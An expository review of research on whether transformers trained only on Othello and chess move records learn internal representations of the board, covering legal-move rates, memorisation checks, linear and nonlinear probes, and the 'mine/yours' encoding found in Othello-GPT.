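# World representations learned from board-game move records

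## Games, move records and next-move prediction

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It learns by predicting the next item in a sequence, which for a language model is a fragment of text. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained transformers on move records, the written lists of moves from board games, mainly Othello and chess. A move record contains no picture of the board, and researchers don't tell the network the rules or even that there is a board. Yet after enough training these networks mostly play legal moves, and researchers have published a small literature on what the networks have learned.

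This work is motivated by a debate about language models. A model trained on text can write code and solve logic puzzles, and people disagree about where the ability comes from. Sceptics attribute it to "surface statistics", which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) describe in *Emergent World Representations* as a long list of correlations among symbols that doesn't reflect the process behind them. They count among the sceptics Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who made a philosophical argument in 2020, and William Merrill and colleagues, who made a mathematical one in 2021. Relying on such correlations is also a practical worry, because those that held in the training data may fail when the data change.

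The rival answer is that the network builds a world model, which for a board game means an internal encoding of the game's state and rules on which its predictions depend. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) cites Sam Bowman for the view that language models build such models of the wider world to some extent. Both answers could be partly right, since a network could track half the board accurately and guess the rest from common patterns in the move records.

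The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a newspaper article. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed using chess instead. A short program can compute the exact position after any list of chess moves, and every move changes the position in a fixed way. Researchers can therefore check whether a network's behavior fits the actual position.

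### Othello

Othello is the simpler of the two games. Two players, Black and White, share a board of 64 squares and a supply of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. *Othello* (Rose, 2005), a strategy book by a former world champion, labels the columns a to h from left to right and the rows 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first.

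To move, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that it outflanks at least one opposing disc. Outflanking means trapping an unbroken straight line of opposing discs, in any direction including diagonals, between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. One move can trap lines in several directions. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require the player to flip every disc that the move outflanks, even when flipping fewer would be better play, and a flipped disc doesn't cause further flips. A player must move if they can outflank a disc, and otherwise loses the turn. When neither side can move, the side with more discs wins.

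Here is the opening that Rose uses to teach the rules.

| Move | Player | Square in the record | Discs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | f5 | e5 |
| 2 | White | f6 | e5 |
| 3 | Black | e6 | e5 |
| 4 | White | f4 | e4, f5 |
| 5 | Black | e3 | e4 |
| 6 | White | c5 | d5, e5 |

The full record of these six moves is "f5 f6 e6 f4 e3 c5". The disc on e5 changed colour four times, but e5 isn't in the record. It can't appear in any game's record, because the four centre squares are full from the start and nobody ever plays there.

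These hidden flips determine which moves are legal next. After f5 and f6, Black has four legal moves: c4, d3, e6 and f7. The move to e6 is legal only because White's last move turned e5 white. If e5 were still black, e6 would be illegal, and c3 and g7 would become legal. Anyone predicting Black's move from the move list has to work out the colour of e5 or use some substitute for it.

The Othello network of Li and colleagues has a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, and no word for a pass. When a player has to pass, the list continues with another move by the opponent, so whether the number of moves so far is odd or even does not reliably show whose turn it is.

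Some information about the board can still be read directly from the move list. A square is occupied if it lies in the centre or has already appeared in the list, and Li and colleagues point out that a simple weighted sum of the moves is enough to compute this. A network could therefore learn never to repeat a square, and so avoid many illegal moves, without learning anything about colour or lines. This is a good example of a surface statistic, because it is true and useful but captures much less than the full rules.

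### Two ways to write down a chess game

Chess has six kinds of piece, each with its own way of moving, and a move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king under attack. The board state includes the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and certain special rights. One such right is castling, a joint move of king and rook that is available only if neither piece has moved before. If White's king moves forward and later moves back, the pieces may stand exactly as they did, but White can no longer castle.

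Most collections of chess games use Portable Game Notation (PGN). Its specification, *PGN-Standard*, represents a move as a letter for the piece followed by the square it moves to, so Nf3 is a knight moving to f3. Pawns have no letter. An "x" marks a capture and a "+" marks an attack on the king. Moves normally omit the starting square, but a pawn capture always includes the letter of the pawn's starting column, as in exd6. Moves by other pieces include the starting square, or part of it, only when two pieces of the same kind could legally move to the same square.

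Only legal moves count in deciding whether a record must specify which piece moved, and this makes records harder to interpret. In an example from the specification, White has knights on c3 and g1. If either can move to e2, the record needs an extra letter, Nce2 or Nge2. But if White's king is on e1, a black bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, the knight on c3 can't move because it would expose the king to the bishop. Only the knight on g1 can reach e2, so the record is just Ne2. To work out which knight moved, a reader has to take the bishop into account, even though it plays no part in the move.

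The other notation comes from the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a protocol that connects chess programs to the software that displays the board. The notation gives a move's starting square followed by its ending square. The protocol document, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, has e2e4 as an example, and e7e8q for a pawn that reaches the last row and becomes a queen. A bishop's move from f1 to b5 is Bb5 in PGN and f1b5 in UCI. UCI includes the starting square, which PGN usually omits, but unlike PGN it doesn't show what kind of piece moved or mark captures and attacks on the king.

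Toshniwal and colleagues chose UCI because it lets a researcher specify a piece by its square. If the researcher feeds the network a game and then the square f1, the network's next output has to be a destination for the piece on f1. In PGN, the corresponding prompt would be "B", which could mean either of White's bishops.

Both notations leave out some of the squares that a move changes. When White castles kingside, UCI records only the king's move, e1g1, and omits the rook's move from h1 to f1. PGN writes O-O, which names no squares. In an en passant capture, a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, part of the international chess federation's rules, includes an example in a sample game. Black's pawn moves to d5, White replies with exd6, and the pawn on d5 is removed. FIDE lets players add "e.p."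 to mark the capture but doesn't require it, and PGN has no mark for it.

Despite these gaps, a full record in either notation determines the board. Someone who knows the rules can replay every move from the opening position, but the networks are not given the rules.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on tokens, the units of its vocabulary. In the Othello network, each token is one move. In Karvonen's chess networks, each token is one character of PGN text, from a set of 32, so the network produces the move Nf3 by predicting "N", then "f", then "3". Once it has produced the "N", the move has to be a knight move.

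The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has 512 entries in both the Othello network and Karvonen's. These vectors start out random and don't encode that e5 is next to e6, so any board geometry the network uses has to come from training.

Each position in the sequence then carries a running vector, known as the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it, in two steps:

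x(t) ← x(t) + Attention(x(1), …, x(t))

x(t) ← x(t) + MLP(x(t))

Attention moves information between positions. For position t, the network computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of information from those positions, and adds the mix to x(t). Each layer of the Othello network does this eight times in parallel with different weights. The network excludes later positions because they contain the answer it is supposed to predict. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time and can combine numbers in ways that a weighted sum cannot. All the numbers computed inside the network are called its activations. After the last layer, a weighted sum turns the vector into one score per token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

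Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty, or loss, is the cross-entropy:

loss = −log q(actual next token)

where q is the probability the network gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1/4 costs 1.39 and a probability of 1/100 costs 4.61. After each batch of games an algorithm adjusts all the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Averaged over many games, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token given everything before it. The formula has no term for legality or for winning, and the board doesn't appear in it anywhere.

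### What the rules fix and what the players choose

A move record mixes two things that have very different sources. Write s(t) for the board state before move t and a(t) for the move. Then

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t))

The function F is the rules of the game. It is the same in every game, whoever is playing, and it involves no chance. The move itself comes from somewhere else:

a(t) ~ π( · | s(t)), restricted to the legal moves L(s(t))

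Here π is the player's policy, the probability that this player chooses each legal move in this position. The game fixes F, but π depends on the person or program that generated the moves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in their chess study, *Transcendence*, but they model the game from one player's side and so count the opponent's reply as part of the transition.

The network's input contains only the moves a(0), a(1), a(2) and so on, not the state s. In principle, the network can recover the state by applying F repeatedly from the known starting position. Different move lists can lead to the same state. In Othello, for example, "f5 f6 e6 f4 e3" and "f5 f4 e3 f6 e6" end in identical positions with White to move. A network that tracks the board could apply what it has learned about that position to both lists, while one that relies on familiar sequences would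 have to learn them separately.

How to predict moves well depends on π. In random games, a program picks each move with equal probability from the legal ones. If there are n legal moves, the best possible prediction assigns probability 1/n to each and zero to everything else, for an average loss of log n. In the Othello position after f5 and f6, that means a quarter each for c4, d3, e6 and f7, and a loss of 1.39. Predicting random games well requires only knowing which moves are legal, and knowledge of strategy doesn't help because the moves are chosen without any.

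Training penalizes a network more for overlooking a legal move than for including an illegal one. If the network adds one illegal square to the four legal moves and spreads its probability evenly over all five, its average loss rises by 0.22. If it instead gives one of the legal moves a probability of only 1% and splits the rest evenly among the other three, the loss rises by about 0.60. In both cases, the loss depends on the board only through the list of legal moves. If researchers find a representation of the board inside such a network, the network learned it without being explicitly trained to represent the board.

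A program playing chess at random would choose each of the twenty legal first moves 5% of the time, but people overwhelmingly prefer a handful, such as e4 and d4. To predict human moves, a network has to learn how people choose. Toshniwal and colleagues divide the task into tracking the board, determining which moves are legal, and learning enough strategy to predict which legal move the player will choose.

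There is usually more than one player in the data, too. For k players who are all equally likely to be the one moving, the best prediction is the average of their policies:

q(a | s) = (1/k) × [π₁(a | s) + … + πₖ(a | s)]

Zhang and colleagues start from this result, which follows from the cross-entropy loss. In real records, the players aren't equally likely at every point, because the earlier moves of a game hint at who is playing and how well. A network can lower its loss by using these hints.

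Human records also distinguish legal from illegal moves less clearly than random records do. If a legal move is so bad that nobody plays it, it is as absent from the data as an illegal move. A network trained on human games can therefore achieve an excellent loss without learning to tell the two apart. Random games include many terrible legal moves, so they are better for studying whether a network has learned the rules, though they provide no information about how people play.

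### The main models

Most of the evidence comes from four groups of models. None of them has the rules or a board built in, whereas AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level, had both.

| Model | Training records | Size | One token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early UCI chess model | up to 200,000 chess games | 12 layers, 85 million parameters | a square (77 tokens in all) | Toshniwal and colleagues |
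| Othello-GPT, synthetic version | 20 million random games | 8 layers, 25 million | a move (60) | Li and colleagues |
| Othello-GPT, championship version | about 140,000 human games, a fifth of them held back for testing | 8 layers, 25 million | a move (60) | Li and colleagues |
| Chess-GPT | 16 million human games from Lichess | 8 layers, 25 million; 16 layers, 50 million | a character (32) | Karvonen |
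| ChessFormer | human games from Lichess, January to October 2023, below a rating cap | 50 million | a character (32) | Zhang and colleagues |

Parameters are the weights adjusted during training. Li and colleagues don't give a parameter count for Othello-GPT; the figure of 25 million is Karvonen's, for a chess network with the same number of layers and the same 512-number vectors. All of these networks are tiny by the standards of current language models. Karvonen trained the smaller Chess-GPT in three days on a single consumer graphics card.

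Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its games, gives each player a rating, an estimate of playing strength based on results against other rated players. PGN files can carry ratings in separate header fields, but ChessFormer's training text contains only the moves and the result of each game. Zhang and colleagues used the ratings to select games from a pool of roughly a billion. They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, so that they could later test whether a model plays better than anyone it learned from.

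The two versions of Othello-GPT differ in the amount of training data as well as in whether the games were random or human. The synthetic version, trained on random play, had well over a hundred times as many games as the championship version, trained on human play. If the championship version does worse at something, the cause could be that human games are poor data for learning the rules, or that there were too few of them. Karvonen suspected the second explanation and chose chess partly for that reason, since people play so much of it online. Chess-GPT's 16 million games are about 120 times as many as the larger of the two human collections used for Othello-GPT. That removes most of the gap in quantity, but the game is also different.

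## What legal play shows about tracking the board

The simplest evidence that these networks track the board is that they play legal moves. The argument goes like this:

1. Given a game it has never seen, the network nearly always picks a legal next move.
2. Which moves are legal depends on the board.
3. The network didn't memorise the games, so it can't be looking up the answer.
4. Therefore the network tracks the board.

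The premises are largely true. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from them, and the size of the gap depends on the game.

### How often the moves are legal

An early chess study, *The Chess Transformer* (Noever, Ciolino and Kalin, 2020), describes further training GPT-2, an OpenAI language model already trained on web text, on 2.8 million chess games. It reports that about 10% of the model's moves were illegal.

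Li and colleagues got far better results in Othello. They went through games held back from training, one move at a time, and checked whether the square the model rated most probable was a legal move. The synthetic version of Othello-GPT chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. A game lasts about 60 moves, so that is one illegal choice in well over a hundred games. The championship version had an error rate of 5.17%, or about three illegal choices per game. An untrained model with random weights had an error rate of 93.29%.

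For Chess-GPT, Karvonen reports that 99.8% of moves were legal with 16 layers and 99.6% with 8.

Later chess results support Karvonen's suspicion that the championship version of Othello-GPT was weak because it had too few games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess networks on either random or human games. The legal rate depended heavily on the number of games and hardly at all on whether they were random or human. With ordinary next-token training on 500,000 games, it was 96.3% for random games and 96.4% for human ones. It rose to 99.86% with 10 million random games and 99.85% with 16 million human games.

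Checking only whether the network's top choice is legal is a lenient test, because the network needs to find just one legal move per position. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Othello-GPT also learns to spread probability evenly over all legal moves, which is the best prediction when games are played at random. An error rate of 0.01% on the top choice doesn't measure how well it does this.

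### Where can the piece on f1 go?

Legal play in Othello takes more than avoiding occupied squares. After f5 and f6, 58 squares are empty but only four are legal moves, so a network that guessed at random among the empty squares would be right about 7% of the time.

Legal play is harder to judge in chess, because a network that chooses its own moves can favour pieces whose moves are easy to get right. Toshniwal and colleagues remove that choice by giving the network the starting square of the next move. Suppose the game so far is e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, and the prompt adds f1. White's bishop on that square can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network answers g1, it may have the wrong kind of piece on f1, since bishops can't move sideways. If it answers g2, it may have lost track of White's pawn there.

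Toshniwal and colleagues trained networks on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 high-quality chess games. They tested each network on 1,000 positions from other games, 51 to 100 moves in, and checked that none of the move sequences leading to those positions appeared in the training data. They left out pawns, whose movements are too limited to be a good test. For each position, they asked about the piece the player actually moved next, and then about another piece chosen at random from those that could legally move.

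They also gave the networks hints during training by inserting a letter for the piece before a random selection of moves, so that g1f3 became N, g1, f3. They labelled 25% of moves in the two smaller training sets, 15% in the largest, and none in the test games. The table shows how often the network's top answer was a legal destination.

| Training games | Piece the player moved | Another movable piece | Piece the player moved, labels in training | Another movable piece, labels in training |
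|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 88.4% | 80.4% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 94.9% | 87.9% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 97.0% | 93.1% |

A piece in this test typically had around five legal destinations, so a random guess among the 64 squares would be legal perhaps one time in ten. Even the network trained on 15,000 games did much better.

The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. With 15,000 games and no labels, 168 of the 1,000 answers were moves that the piece on the starting square could not make in any position. With 50,000 games there were 16 such errors, and with 200,000 there was one. Moves through a blocking piece fell more slowly, from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king under attack fell from 40 to 12. A network needs the positions of several pieces at once to avoid these last two kinds of error.

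Labels giving the type of piece on a square helped most when training games were scarce, and almost all of the improvement was in one kind of error. In the network trained on 15,000 games, the labels cut wrong-piece errors from 168 to 20, while blocked-path errors went from 48 to 58 and exposed-king errors from 40 to 38. This is fairly good evidence that, without labels, this network was playing illegal moves because it had lost track of which piece was where. With 200,000 games, the labels made little difference.

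The labels also let the researchers test whether the network could locate a piece, rather than predict where it might go. They gave the network a game followed by "N" and checked whether it output the square of a knight that could legally move. With 200,000 training games, it was right 100.0% of the time for the type of piece that the player moved next and 99.6% for other types. These networks were given some direct information about pieces in training, so the result is weaker evidence about what a network learns from moves alone.

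The drop from 97.7% to 91.9% for pieces that the player didn't move is harder to interpret, as is another result from the same network. When a piece had n legal destinations, only 85.6% of the network's n most probable answers were legal. Pointless legal moves are almost as rare in human games as illegal ones, so the network may track the board correctly and still fail this test. But Toshniwal and colleagues also suggest that the network may imitate the way players avoid blocked paths and checks without having learned a general procedure for doing so.

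### Could the networks have memorised the games?

Othello has too many possible games to store them all. There are about 24.6 million ways to play the first ten moves, more than the 20 million games in the synthetic training set, so a new random game will usually diverge early from every training game.

Li and colleagues tested memorisation more directly. On their board the starting discs mirror Rose's, and Black can open with c5, d6, e3 or f4. They trained a network on a new set of 20 million games, none of which began with c5, so a quarter of the game tree was missing. The network's error rate was still only 0.02%. Even if games beginning with c5 made up a quarter of the test and contained all the errors, the error rate within them would be 0.08%.

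Li and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in this test, since some boards from the missing games probably came up in training through a different order of moves. But the network could benefit from that only by treating move lists that lead to the same board as equivalent, which is close to tracking the board.

Karvonen ran a simpler check on Chess-GPT. He took a random sample of 100 of its games and searched for them in the training data. By the tenth turn, or 20 moves counting both sides, none of them matched a game in that data. According to Balogh and Jelasity, the Lichess games in this collection average about 70 moves, so most of a typical game comes after that point.

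These tests rule out replaying whole games from memory, but not piecing games together from short familiar stretches. Noever and colleagues asked whether a Markov chain, a program that picks each move based only on the last few, could string together enough plausible moves to fool a casual observer.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained a version of their network whose attention reached back only 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. With 50,000 training games, this limit lowered the legal rate from 92.9% to 86.0%. Older moves evidently help, as expected if the network needs information about where a piece ended up long ago. But information from older moves can still travel forward in steps, from one layer to the next, so this isn't a clean test of the Markov idea.

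### A game where ignoring the board works

A network that plays legal moves in games it hasn't memorised could still be tracking nothing. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect Four they call cumulative Connect-4. The board is upright, with seven columns and n rows. Two players take turns dropping discs into the columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal as long as its column has room.

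A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. Yet on a board with 1,000 rows, any column it outputs will be legal in more than 99% of board states.

The arithmetic is short. Each column holds between 0 and n discs, so there are (n + 1)⁷ possible states, and in n⁷ of them no column is full. The share of states in which every column is legal is

(n / (n + 1))⁷

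For n = 1,000 rows, this is 99.3% of board states. Over a whole game in which the players choose at random among the open columns, about 98.5% of the model's moves are legal, since the columns only start to fill near the end. With the six rows of an ordinary Connect Four set, the formula gives 34% of board states.

A high legal-move rate doesn't guarantee that a model has learned anything about the board. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if the next tokens it allows are exactly the legal ones after every possible sequence. But a model can be nearly perfect on next moves and still be far from recovering the rules.

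The Cumulative Connect-4 example depends on a board that almost never affects which moves are legal, whereas in Othello and chess the board constantly affects this. Black's first move in Othello, on Rose's board, can be c4, d3, e6 or f5. After f5, White can play d6, f4 or f6, none of which was legal a move earlier. In chess written in UCI, the same move can't be legal on two consecutive turns, because its starting square would have to hold a white piece on one turn and a black piece on the next. A model that gave the same answer every time would fail almost immediately in both games, so the example gives no reason to think an equally crude trick would reach 99% in either.

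A smaller problem in both games is that two different boards can allow the same next moves. After e2e4, White has the same legal moves whether Black replies a7a6 or h7h6. Missing which pawn had moved would not lead a network to predict an illegal move on White's turn, although it might on Black's. Vafa and colleagues address this by comparing longer continuations.

A network can also have a high average without having learned a rule that rarely matters. If a rule determines whether a move is legal in only one case in 500, a network that hasn't learned it can still play 99.8% legal moves. Toshniwal and colleagues found something like this in their network trained on 200,000 games. They counted the answers that left the player's own king in check (under attack), and sorted them by whether the king was already in check and whether the prompt named the king or another piece.

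| Situation | Errors, piece the player moved | Errors, another movable piece |
|---|---|---|
| In check, king moves | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
| In check, another piece moves | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
| Not in check, king moves | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
| Not in check, another piece moves | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

Most positions are in the bottom row, where the network made no such errors. When another piece had to deal with a check, the network failed about a quarter of the time on the player's own choice of piece and about half the time on a random one. The counts are small, and some of the random prompts were strange, such as one where the queen's only legal move put it where it could be captured. This weakness isn't apparent from the network's overall accuracy on the first set of prompts, which was 97.7%.

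In Othello too, a high rate of legal moves doesn't show that a network uses the board state researchers find in it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a tiny network, with one layer and one set of attention weights, that played legal moves about 95% of the time, roughly as often as the championship version of Othello-GPT. They found a board state encoded in their one-layer networks, but when they altered it, the predicted moves didn't change to match. The networks may have relied on the board in some other form.

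Kenneth Li, the lead author of the Othello-GPT work, illustrates the problem with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* Two friends play Othello by an open window, calling out their moves. A crow outside, which can't see the board, listens over many visits and then starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. The friends can't tell from the calls alone whether the crow is following the game or combining patterns it has overheard, such as common openings. They get more evidence when they find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in the pattern of the discs.

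## Reading the board from the network's activations

If the network represents the board, its activations should contain a pattern that matches the board. Researchers look for this pattern with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a fact, such as the content of a square, from the activations. Training the probe doesn't change the network.

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square and each layer of Othello-GPT. Write x for the 512 numbers in the residual stream after a given layer, at the position of the latest move. The simplest probe is linear:

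p = softmax(Wx)

W is a grid of 3 × 512 weights, so Wx is three weighted sums of the activations, one each for black, white and empty. Softmax turns these sums into probabilities. A program that replays the game supplies the correct answers, and training adjusts W so that the probabilities match them. Li and colleagues trained on 80% of their examples and measured the error rate on the rest.

They also tried a two-layer probe:

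p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This small addition lets the probe combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out what is on the square. That alone is a weak finding, because the list of moves also contains enough information, and even a network with random weights preserves some of it. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda points out that a powerful enough probe could extract the moves and compute the board itself, so it would be accurate even if the network had not computed the board at all. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare the results with those from an untrained network. Even a good result doesn't show whether the network uses the information, so they test that separately by changing the activations.

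Li and colleagues' lowest error rates, each from the best layer, were as follows.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship version | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic version | 20.4% | 1.7% |

For comparison, always answering "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time over a whole game. The two-layer probe did hardly any better than the linear one on the untrained network, so the probe wasn't computing the board by itself. On the synthetic version, the two-layer probe's error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, which suggests that the network builds up the board gradually. But the linear probe's error didn't fall below 20% at any layer. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation doesn't have a simple linear form.

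### Mine and yours

That conclusion was surprising because a linear encoding would be the easiest for the network to use. Its layers start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they could read a linearly encoded fact directly. According to Nanda, the researcher Chris Olah predicted that the two-layer probe was computing the colours from something simpler that the network did encode linearly. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the encoding was nonlinear.

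Nanda found the answer by looking at individual neurons. One neuron in the sixth layer became active on odd-numbered moves when a certain square was white and another was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases, the first square held a disc belonging to the opponent of the player about to move, and the second held one of that player's own discs.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player to move. Accuracy rose from layer to layer and peaked at 99.6%. A linear probe for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0% in the same tests.

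A little algebra explains why changing the labels makes such a difference. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then

m = c × t

is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since t × t is always 1, it also follows that c = m × t.

| Player to move (t) | Owner (m) | Colour (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, +1 | mine, +1 | black, +1 |
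| Black, +1 | yours, −1 | white, −1 |
| White, −1 | mine, +1 | white, −1 |
| White, −1 | yours, −1 | black, +1 |

Suppose the activations encode m and t linearly, and a probe tries to recover the colour from a weighted sum

S = a·m + b·t + k

answering "black" when S is positive and "white" when it is negative. In the two black rows, S equals a + b + k and −a − b + k, which add up to 2k. In the two white rows, S equals −a + b + k and a − b + k, which also add up to 2k. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of a, b and k works.

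A two-layer probe has no such difficulty. The formula

c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

gives the right colour in all four rows. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' two-layer probe learned something of this kind.

The accuracy of the failed probes fits this explanation. A probe that could tell empty squares from occupied ones but guessed the colour at random would be right about 73% of the time, close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured. Nanda also trained a linear probe on odd-numbered moves only. On those moves t is nearly always the same, so colour and ownership are effectively equivalent, and the probe was almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on even-numbered moves once Nanda reversed its answers.

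In hindsight, encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the task well. A move is legal if a line of "yours" discs lies between the empty square and a "mine" disc, whichever colour is moving. If the network encoded discs as black and white, it would need two versions of that rule.

Nanda and colleagues' linear probes on an untrained network were right only 34% to 37% of the time, which is hard to interpret because always answering "empty" would do better. Li and colleagues' probes on an untrained network were right about 73% of the time. The higher figure is the fairer baseline, and probes on the trained network still beat it easily.

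The network doesn't seem to have a second linear encoding of the board, at least at the layer tested. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes training probes that were 99.4% accurate, erasing the directions they used from the activations, and training new probes on what was left. The new probes were 33% accurate. This is again below the score for always answering "empty", so the exact number shouldn't be given much weight.

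Linear probes can recover more than the contents of the squares. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to identify the discs flipped by the latest move. These reached an F1 score of 97%, where 100% would mean finding every flipped disc with no false alarms. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) replaced moves in real games with illegal ones and trained a linear probe to detect the substitutions. It was right 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A second probe classified moves as legal, on an occupied square, outflanking nothing, or legal only for the other player. It was right 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

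### Thirteen possibilities per square

Nanda and colleagues' methods worked on the synthetic version of Othello-GPT, but Karvonen notes that they gave poor results on the one trained on human games. This left open whether a network needs huge numbers of random games before it encodes a board clearly. Chess-GPT made it possible to test this because it was trained on far more human games.

A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible states. Karvonen's probe for each square is therefore a 512 × 13 grid of weights, again followed by softmax. He trained the probes on 10,000 games that the network had never seen and tested them on another 10,000.

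| Network | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |

Accuracy overstates how well a probe reads a chess board, because at least half the squares are always empty and a probe scores well just by recognising them. Karvonen also gives F1 scores for each kind of piece, which avoid this problem. For the opponent's bishops, the score was 0.996 in the trained 16-layer network and 0.480 in the untrained one. No kind of piece scored below 0.97 in either trained network or above 0.69 in an untrained one. So the probes can find the pieces, and human games are good enough for a network to learn the board if there are plenty of them.

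The sixth of eight layers gave the most accurate board in the smaller network, and the twelfth of sixteen did in the larger. Karvonen found this odd, since one might expect a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. The larger network took twice as many layers to reach its most accurate board, though that board was slightly more accurate than the smaller network's.

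The chess result doesn't show whether the network encodes pieces as mine and yours. Karvonen assumed that it does, following Nanda and colleagues, and trained one set of 64 probes on White's moves and another on Black's. But within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes would work equally well if the network encoded white and black. The probes' 13 classes leave out castling rights and other parts of the board state that aren't pieces.

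### What a probe could get from easy cues

A probe might score well by using simple clues about the board. In Othello, the player who placed a disc on a square often still owns it, so a probe could get many squares right even if the network recorded only who played where. Probing an untrained network is an imperfect check for this, because that network may scramble the clues too much for a simple probe to find them.

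Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures the value of such clues directly. He trains ordinary classifiers on simple descriptions of the input, without using the network at all, and calls their accuracy the floor. The ceiling is the best accuracy anyone could get from the full input. In Othello it is 100%, since the moves determine the board. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's score becomes the share of it that the probe recovers:

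U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg computed three floors for Othello-GPT, using random games and adding more information each time.

| Information available | Floor, black/white/empty | Floor, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 62% | 62% |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and its distance from the latest move | 66% | 66% |
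| Also whether anyone has ever played there, who, and how long ago | 80% | 81% |

The last row describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. Any result above this baseline has to come from accounting for flips, which are the hard part of tracking an Othello board.

The linear probe for black and white was 74.5% accurate, below the 80% floor set by disc placement alone, so it provides no evidence that the network computes flips. Simple placement clues can't explain the 98.6% accuracy of the linear probe for mine and yours, which closed 92% of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy.

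Garg's two-layer probe for black and white scored 89.2%, which closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. That is far below Li and colleagues' 98.3%, but Garg had only about 4,700 positions per square to work with and treats his probe scores as lower bounds. If the baseline is the same for Li and colleagues' games, their probe closed about 91% of the gap.

Garg acknowledges that the choice of clues matters. A classifier that used rules of thumb to guess which discs had flipped would raise the baseline and shrink the share of accuracy credited to the network. But its guesses would have to be very accurate to account for 98.6%, since the classifier given who had played where was right only about 65% of the time on occupied squares.

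Garg's analysis doesn't cover chess. A similar baseline for chess might assign each square the last piece recorded as moving there, and would probably score well above the 75% obtained from an untrained network. The gap between 75% and 99.6% may therefore overstate how much of the board Chess-GPT had to compute.

### A map of the board inside the probes

A linear probe for Othello finds 192 directions in the activations, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The probe doesn't relate the direction for "e5 is mine" to the directions for "e6 is mine" or "e5 is yours". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses a different kind of probe to look for such relationships.

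Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content. It also learns a linear map M that turns the activations x into a small grid of numbers, B = M(x). The score for square s having content c is

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe multiplies the grid by the square's vector on one side and the content's vector on the other. All 64 squares share the same three content vectors, so the probe can succeed only if the directions for different squares follow a common pattern.

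With 52 numbers per square and two per content, the probe reached 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 adjustable weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress the linear probes to about the same size, accuracy fell to 85%, so keeping the accuracy with fewer weights depends on this particular pattern. Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same data, and the new kind reached 99.2% accuracy and the linear kind 99.4%.

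The square vectors also contain a rough map of the board, even though nobody told the network which squares are neighbours. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the vectors most similar to each square's vector belonged to squares that touch it, and most of the others belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

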